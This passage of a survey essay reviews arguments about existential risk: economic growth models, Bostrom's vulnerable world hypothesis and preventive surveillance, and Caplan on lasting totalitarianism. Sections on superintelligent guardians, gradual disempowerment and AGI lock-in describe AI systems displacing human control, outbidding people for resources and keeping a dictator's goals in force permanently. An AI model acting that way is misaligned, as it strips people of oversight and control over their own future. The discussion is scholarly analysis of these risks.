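Thorstad calls the economic argument "probably the best argument" for a time of perils. The argument generalises from pollution, which some economists think first rises as a country gets richer and then falls, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. As people get richer, they benefit less from buying more goods and have more to lose if their surroundings become dangerous, so they spend a growing share of their income on protection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that economic models of this kind seem consistent with the data. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk would follow a similar curve, and he and Trammell, an economist, later rebuilt the model.

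Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a case without policy, in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Suppose *A* has to pass through a dangerous stretch in which the hazard is 0.2 per cent per year. If the passage takes 50 years, it adds 0.1 to the total risk. If technology advances twice as fast, the passage takes 25 years and adds only 0.05. Faster growth may well raise the hazard next year, because it brings the dangerous technology sooner, but humanity spends less time exposed to it.

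In this version, if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total risk to be finite, faster growth reduces that total. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and slowing down can only postpone it. Permanent stagnation also leads to catastrophe, because the hazard stays at the same level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear confrontations again, and if it kept repeating the century, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

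The model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall only once it adds a government, or "planner", which decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1, and people consume *A* multiplied by *x*. At *x* = 1 they give up nothing for safety. A lower *x* might mean banning a dangerous production process or spending money on detecting pandemics. The hazard is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, so better technology (a higher *A*) raises it and more caution (a lower *x*) reduces it.

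Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β* is larger than *α*, which means that whenever technology advances, society can reduce the hazard by keeping consumption where it was and devoting all the extra capacity to safety. If this assumption were false, the hazard could fall only if people became steadily poorer. It is probably true for many dangers. But anyone who believes the vulnerable world hypothesis has reason to doubt it, since no amount of ordinary safety spending might be enough to protect people from a weapon that anybody could make at home.

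The planner weighs present consumption against the chance of losing the future, and may discount that future heavily. At first people are poor and value consumption highly, so the planner sacrifices none of it, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner begins to reduce *x*, and the hazard eventually falls.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare can't rise above a ceiling, however much the person consumes. The planner then has less and less to gain from more consumption and a lot to lose from a catastrophe, so it drives the hazard down exponentially, and the total risk is finite. If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls in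 proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, which is just too slow to keep the total risk finite. If *γ* is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Humanity therefore has a lasting chance of survival only if *γ* is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature.

They illustrate the model with a simulation that begins in 1949. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and they set the present hazard at about 0.1 per cent per year to match the Stern Review. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, to nearly 0.2 per cent, then starts to fall. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making from now on. Jumping forward ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

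A 65 per cent chance is much better than none, but the risk of catastrophe is still more than one in three, even though the planner never makes a mistake. Safety also requires society to give up an ever larger share of what it could consume. With these numbers, *x* eventually falls by 1.2 per cent a year, halving about every 58 years. People still get richer, but by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their argument is not a case against regulation, because one of the main benefits of growth in the model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

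### When faster growth makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe several conditions under which their conclusion fails. One is that most of the danger is transition risk. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves its duration, so the total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is above 1, doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, so the total risk rises. This might happen if scientists had no time to learn from one dangerous experiment before beginning the next. If all risk were transition risk, the safest course would be to stop progress permanently.

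A planner's precautions can make speed less harmful, because some cover many dangers at once. A city that tests its wastewater for new diseases gets early warning of an accident at any of its laboratories, however many it has. But safety equipment for each laboratory costs the same whether the experiments happen together or one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that in other plausible models faster growth would not reduce transition risk.

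Growth can also outpace safety measures that take a fixed time to develop. Diplomats may need twenty years to negotiate a treaty however fast scientists work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which protective measures improve at a fixed rate while technology accelerates. The acceleration raises the total risk over time from finite to infinite, so humanity loses the chance of survival it would otherwise have had.

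The most serious doubt is whether governments would choose policy as well as the model's planner does. Thorstad, criticising the 2020 version, objected that safety is a global public good. Every country benefits from it but would rather others paid for it, so the world spends too little on it. Election cycles and the neglect of future people make this worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer part of the objection, since their result holds even for a planner who cares little about the distant future. They also answer Thorstad's complaint that the earlier model treated consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. But they grant that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth. The Covid-19 response and the Biological Weapons Convention give little reason to think that governments come close to the best policy.

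Rivalry is a different problem from free-riding, and wealth may do nothing to solve it. A participant in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that states may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise allows that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing, and considers a hazard that keeps rising slowly with consumption. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brought AGI sooner, but whether this made a disaster more or less likely depended on which side of a cutoff the firms were on.

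In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanently stopping technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing a single dangerous technology, because the model's results concern progress as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down everything. A contributor to the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* observed that most people worried about existential risk are trying to increase the share of resources spent on safety, and few are trying to slow growth.

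### Would machines be more reliable?

Human institutions have to keep the risk low with new people in every generation. A thousand centuries is about 4,000 generations, and any one of them might forget why a safeguard exists or elect somebody who abolishes it. One could conclude that people will never be reliable enough, and that only a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could keep the risk low for that long, provided its goals were aligned with human values.

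Bostrom argues that such a system could greatly improve humanity's "collective safety" by predicting the consequences of major decisions, helping states to avoid war and developing defences against new biological weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, want an indefinite worldwide ban. Yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help the world through the transition, which suggests that they have little confidence in people as they are now.

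Machines have some advantages as guardians. A computer can store exact copies of its instructions in many places and correct any that become corrupted, so its goals need not drift from one generation to the next. It also doesn't age or retire. Thorstad's case against a time of perils doesn't rule out machine guardians. He leaves them aside because he thinks they raise too many questions about AI for one paper.

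The handover would itself be dangerous. Suppose it carries the one in five chance of catastrophe that Ord's estimates imply, and that if it goes well the hazard is 0.01 per cent per century from then on. Humanity would then have a 72 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. To do as well without the machines, people would have to keep the hazard at about 0.03 per cent per century. Even if the handover carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, they would have to keep it below 0.08 per cent. Over a single century, however, people would do better than a handover with a one in five risk if they kept the hazard below 20 per cent.

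These figures make the machines look better over long periods only because they depend on an assumption, for which there is no evidence, that the hazard afterwards would be tiny. Several superintelligences working for rival states might be as dangerous to one another as the states are now. A single one would avoid this, but safety would then depend entirely on whether its builders had given it the right goals. Exact copying preserves mistakes as well as good intentions, so a machine with slightly wrong goals might keep those goals for a million years, whereas people under a bad human government can at least hope that the next rulers will be better.

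Perhaps people could have much of the benefit without a handover. A government could ask a superintelligence for advice on preventing a war and still make the decision itself. A human-guided civilisation could accept nearly everything on Bostrom's list as help of this kind. But it would remain human-guided only if people kept making real decisions after the machines became better at making them.

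### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people might lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved gradually and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because they depend on human labour and thought. Voting and consumer choice also give people some deliberate control, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is at least as important, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a society without it.

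Their main example is the economy. Consumers buy about 70 per cent of what the United States produces, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas do useful work, and because the customer has earned money by doing useful work too. If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, workers would have less to spend, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

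Firms would find it hard to hold back from relying on AI. One that insisted on human approval for every investment would make slower and worse decisions than its competitors, and might go out of business. AI systems can also work without rest, and a company can copy a trained system but not a trained employee. People who expected machines to take over a profession would stop training for it, and employers would stop paying for the training, so the skills needed to supervise the machines might disappear before the machines were ready.

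Citizens could lose political influence too. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and it would have less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from AI companies. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and each change in the companies' favour would make the next one easier.

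Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme loss of human economic power. In the milder case, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. The economy grows quickly, but a growing share of its output is for machines. In the extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the milder outcome would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the world's resources to their own ends. If that loss were permanent, it would meet their definition of an existential catastrophe.

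If they are right, making each AI system obey its owner isn't enough. A perfectly obedient system could still help a company replace its workers or a ruler govern without public consent. They add that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with the past is persuasive up to a point. Brutal regimes have always needed soldiers, officials and farmers, which limited how far they could neglect human needs, and AI could remove that limit. Their prediction that people would let this happen is weaker. They expect AI to make coordinated resistance more difficult because it would give states more influence over what people believe, but they describe how this could happen without showing that it is likely.

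In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes the danger worse. He thinks real societies would also push back. People would organise against losing their jobs, parties would compete for their votes, and some countries would adopt AI much more slowly than others. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. On this view, a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely because billions of people would have to watch it happen without seriously opposing it.

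Opposition might also increase the danger. Jedlička expects that anticipating very powerful AI could be enough to cause violent conflict or a sudden break in how societies work, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. A country that slowed down might also fall behind one that did not, so resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries to protect people's influence worldwide.

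It would also have to keep succeeding. If people had a 1 per cent risk of permanently losing control each century, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of still being in control after 100 centuries, even if no war, pandemic or rebellious machine ever harmed them.

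## How much control would a very dangerous technology require?

Wealth alone could not make humanity safe if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis were true.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

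Bostrom's main example of luck is that nuclear weapons are hard to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very expensive to produce. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment supposes instead that glass, metal and a battery would have been enough.

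In this scenario Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. Few other physicists will agree to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government then has to close university departments without explaining why, and the physicists it excludes will wonder what the danger is. Some will work it out, and one of them may tell a colleague to show off, or publish because he thinks the ban is wrong. If 100 people know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. Scientists abroad could also make the same discovery.

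Once the method is public, the government can control only the materials, which leads to the raids and executions described earlier. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, although in it extortionists, nihilists and curious people destroy many cities. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. If civilisation recovers, people will remember the method or rediscover it.

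### The hypothesis

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for the present world order, which he defines by three features.

States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing. Murder, for example, still happens in the best-governed countries. The capacity for global governance is also limited, since there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have a wide range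 of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means a global catastrophe that meets Bostrom's threshold. He also mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but an argument for the weaker version does not establish the stronger one. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. The danger could end if somebody invented an affordable defence, and even without one the world could survive by changing how it governs itself.

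### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the people who would use it whatever the punishment (the "apocalyptic residual") make devastation extremely likely. A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still fit this definition. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion.

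In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to cause the destruction. The example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered fairly little damage, and even a peaceful government might have attacked for fear that the other side was about to. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom also sees a version of this danger in a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it.

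In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or factory owner would make much difference, but each would have a reason to keep emitting. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity to adopt a harmful practice, even if adoption on that scale would devastate civilisation.

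A Type-0 vulnerability can cause a catastrophe by accident, without malice or bad incentives. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into another form, called strange matter, and destroys the Earth. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test proved them right. But in 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not contribute to the reaction.

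A disaster counts as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without a rival. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and tested the bomb anyway because they feared Hitler would get one first, Bostrom would treat the case as closer to a safe first strike.

### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two can help only a little.

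Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and if it succeeded, it would lead to permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe. It makes more sense to discourage particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and to develop protective technologies first. But delaying a dangerous technology only helps if somebody eventually finds a good defence, and for some weapons there may never be one.

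As for motives, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. If it allowed an average person to kill at least a million people, he thinks the number each user could kill might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of users needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten.

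Suppose that 10,000 people would use the weapon, and that the number of users needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Reducing the number of willing users to 5,000 would prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 were needed, and the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent.

This reasoning is convincing for a weapon that all 10,000 people could easily obtain, but less convincing for one so hard to make that only an occasional plot succeeds, because halving the number of plotters would then roughly halve the annual risk of catastrophe. Cutting that risk from 1 per cent to half a per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe within a century from 63 per cent to 39 per cent. Bostrom accepts that for several years only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a new weapon, and that careful screening of staff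 would help during that time.

Changing motives is more promising when only a few states have the weapon. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But changing motives would do little about mass temptation. If people became altruistic enough to resist a gain of up to 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, that would help only when the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

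Bostrom also finds gaps in more familiar precautions. Keeping a discovery secret does not stop others from making it, and restricting materials does not work if they are as common as glass. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves policing that stops people before they act. To illustrate this, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other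 sensors. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people watch the officers for abuses. Bostrom chose Orwellian-sounding names to remind readers what else such a system could do.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 figure illustrates what would be affordable and is not a forecast of the price. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

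The policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose 8,000 people each tried once to release a germ, any one of which could devastate the world. The police could miss only about one attempt in 76,000 if they were to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. They could make more mistakes if each attacker could destroy only one city, but stopping 95 per cent of the attacks would still leave 400 cities destroyed. Officers would also have to review about 8 million recordings a day if the software wrongly flagged one wearer in a thousand daily.

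Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a clear danger before building such a system. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. The authorities would then have days or hours to respond, but a reliable system would take many years to build. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it might reduce that risk.

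In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) explores whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done to individuals, though they know more about most people than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. Past surveillance systems mainly served the regimes that ran them and had little outside oversight, so he thinks they could be much improved. But he does not offer a design. Companies also cannot imprison their customers, so their record is a poor guide to what a government would do with the same information.

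### Global governance

Surveillance within countries would not prevent a safe first strike, because the attackers would be states. Bostrom suggests that such surveillance might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states' power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. A global institution would have to forbid all states to use the weapon and enforce the ban with inspections. It might also keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

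A germ that could kill billions after one release would require both policing and global governance. If even one country refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, a would-be attacker could work there. Bostrom compares such a country, even one with an otherwise admirable government, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

| Vulnerability | Who would cause the devastation | What might prevent it |
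|---|---|---|
| Type-1 ("easy nukes") | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Preventive policing in every country, and global governance if some states refuse |
| Type-2a ("safe first strike") | A few states or other powerful actors | Global governance |
| Type-2b ("worse global warming") | A great many people, each doing slight damage | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
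| Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") | People who follow normal precautions but are unlucky | Greater caution, as long as nobody more reckless follows |

The Cold War makes Bostrom pessimistic that states would cooperate in time. Both superpowers knew that they might be annihilated, and together they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Under his hypothesis, the global authority could be a single superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency. It would not have to be democratic or a formal institution.

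### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the possible harms of control because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are minor. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

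Readers disagree about when Bostrom thinks mass surveillance would be necessary. In his summary for policymakers, he writes that any general ability to cope with Type-1 technologies would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. One reader described his claim too narrowly in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, in which Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world government would increase the total risk. The reader protested that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a germ that could kill billions after a single use. Bostrom does not recommend building worldwide surveillance now, and suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories. One of his colleagues, replying to another critic, pointed out that Bostrom thinks general protection would also require global governance.

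### Would enough people want to use it?

Some critics think the hypothesis exaggerates the number of people who want mass destruction. It already seems possible to do far more damage than terrorists have done, so perhaps such people are rarer or less competent than we fear, or existing precautions work better than we think. Many violent groups also have political aims, and governments could negotiate with all but those who want destruction for its own sake.

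But the hypothesis requires only a few such people, and some certainly exist. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 but killed nobody, because it used a harmless strain. This failure is evidence that biological weapons were hard to make in 1993, but the hypothesis concerns a future in which something equally deadly is easy to make. The other three types of vulnerability do not depend on anybody wanting mass destruction.

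The number of would-be destroyers may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of them. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance creates more people who hate civilisation, making the world still more vulnerable. He would try to break it by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising their victims and followers.

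A novel is weak evidence for this effect, and Ćirković does not estimate its size. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling their number should not increase the risk by much more. The vicious circle would be more worrying if weapons were hard to use, because the risk would then depend more on how many people tried to use them.

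### Would defences keep pace?

Optimists often reply that the technology that helps attackers will help defenders too. For example, if AI helps somebody design a germ, it could also help other people design a vaccine. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) complains that most predictions about which side a technology will favour rely on intuition, and he thinks the balance between attack and defence is usually stable.

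Even a rare change could make the hypothesis true, though, and nuclear weapons seem to have been one. After more than eighty years, no country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. States have instead relied on the threat of retaliation, which would not deter an anonymous attacker or one who wanted to die.

Defences also take time to develop. According to The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions, observing the effects and improving them. They cannot safely do this with a technology that might cause a catastrophe the first time it goes wrong.

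The optimists are right that nobody can judge a technology in isolation. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials. Similarly, whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. A technology that would be a black ball today might be a grey one in a century, once people have developed better defences.

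### Does the urn contain a black ball?

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life, but now doubts it. He thinks much depends on whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning simple instructions for causing a catastrophe cheaply.

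One argument for a friendly world is that if there were an easy recipe for catastrophe, it would already have happened by accident in Earth's history. Nielsen replies that natural processes combine molecules at random, and there are so many possible arrangements that billions of years of chance events have tried only a minute fraction of them. Somebody who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

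Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet covered in magnesium sand, whose grains have a thin protective coating, and with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a strong spark with a little extra oxygen might start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then almost any of them could start such a fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Even if the chemistry is right, the example suggests only that a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it, not that ours is.

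The urn is a crude model, because if every ball is a complete surprise, nobody can choose which inventions to avoid. Bostrom concedes this, and suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or elastic bands between them so that drawing one pulls out others. Ćirković thinks Bostrom should have gone further. He argues that because inventions build on one another, researchers could draw a "tech tree" showing which depend on which, then identify and avoid the dangerous branches. He compares Bostrom to a driver who despairs of repairing his car because it has thousands of parts, when a mechanic who understands the engine would know where to look.

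The space of possible technologies may be far too complicated to map, especially since the most surprising inventions have the weakest links to what people already know. Ćirković thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptics, because experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But Wright's mistake does not show that this particular map is possible. A mechanic understands engines because people have already built and repaired millions of them, and nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that have not been invented.

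A good map of dangerous technologies would also be dangerous, because risk assessment can increase risk by revealing dangerous information, as Bostrom notes. If the map showed that passing an electric current through metal and glass causes a nuclear explosion, its makers would face Szilard's problem of warning people without telling them how to cause the explosion. A map seems most useful for technologies that need rare materials or large laboratories, because governments could restrict the materials and laboratories without keeping the idea secret.

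Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Even a catastrophic invention would not prove that the catastrophe had been almost inevitable. People therefore rely heavily on intuitions from their own fields. A physicist who knows how unexpected the chain reaction was may think another surprise like it is quite likely, while an economist may not. If the physicist gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance and the economist gives it 5 per cent, then by Bostrom's reasoning the physicist has about ten times as strong a reason to favour tighter control.

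## How could strict control itself do lasting harm?

The strict control that Bostrom describes could do harm that outlasts the danger. A tyrant might capture a global authority and keep it permanently. An honest authority might make a fatal mistake because no rival was left to show it a better way, or it might ban the research that would have protected people. Warnings of catastrophe, even false ones, might also lead governments to do something worse than the danger.

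### How totalitarian states have ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. Totalitarian governments try to remake human nature by imposing an official ideology, a single party, police terror and central control of the economy. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan thinks this was mostly luck rather than a result of totalitarianism itself, so a permanent version is still a concern.

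The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of their people starved. Both systems softened when new leaders were unwilling to go on accepting the harm. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work for themselves again. Gorbachev's moderate reforms went further than he intended, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan believes the Soviet leadership could have avoided this by considering only hardliners for the top job.

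New leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it also stops learning from the rest of the world. Eventually it may fall so far behind that a neighbour can overthrow it at little risk.

Caplan fears that countries could unite democratically to deal with shared dangers, and that a totalitarian movement could later take over the government they had created. Because a world government would have no neighbours, the next generation of leaders would grow up without a freer society to compare with their own. The regime could stagnate without falling behind anybody, and no foreign army could remove it. To survive, it would only have to make sure that each new leader was as committed as the one before.

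Caplan thinks future technology could help with that too. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics in the party, new drugs might make people docile, and genetic screening might keep independent-minded people out of power. If doctors could extend life indefinitely, the leader might never need a successor.

He doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. Stalin's successors kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat to them came from doubters inside the party. If he is right, Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would be less dangerous than the global authority behind it. But party officials would presumably have to wear the tags too, and recordings of their private conversations would be a good way to find the doubters.

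Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically. He worries that it could later turn totalitarian, with no free countries left as a "safety valve". Neither could point to an example, since there has never been a world government.

### Caplan's 5 per cent

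Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. He also estimates how that chance would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
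| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening becomes available, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

On these figures, political unification matters far more than genetics. A world that ended up with one country would be 250 times as likely to suffer a lasting tyranny as one that kept all its countries.

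Caplan's figures fit poorly with another of his predictions. If a single world state carries a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, and the overall chance is 5 per cent, the chance of a single world state is at most 20 per cent. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If he put the chance of that at 60 per cent, his overall estimate would have to be at least 15 per cent. He may have meant a loose world government that left countries formally independent, but he doesn't say so.

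Caplan called his estimate guesswork. He wrote on the economics blog Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone who feared for their own future after reading the chapter was taking him too seriously.

### AI as a permanent successor

Caplan paid little attention to AI. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world, but Caplan thought that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that. More recent writers take Bostrom's idea much more seriously.

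80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* names foreign rivals, resistance at home and the death of leaders as the three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes. AI might weaken all three. A country with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or frighten them into submission. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people, but autonomous weapons would obey. And a dictator could order an AI system to keep enforcing his wishes after his death.

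The fullest analysis of this that 80,000 Hours had seen is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without drift, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution at the start, and they don't claim that anyone will do this.

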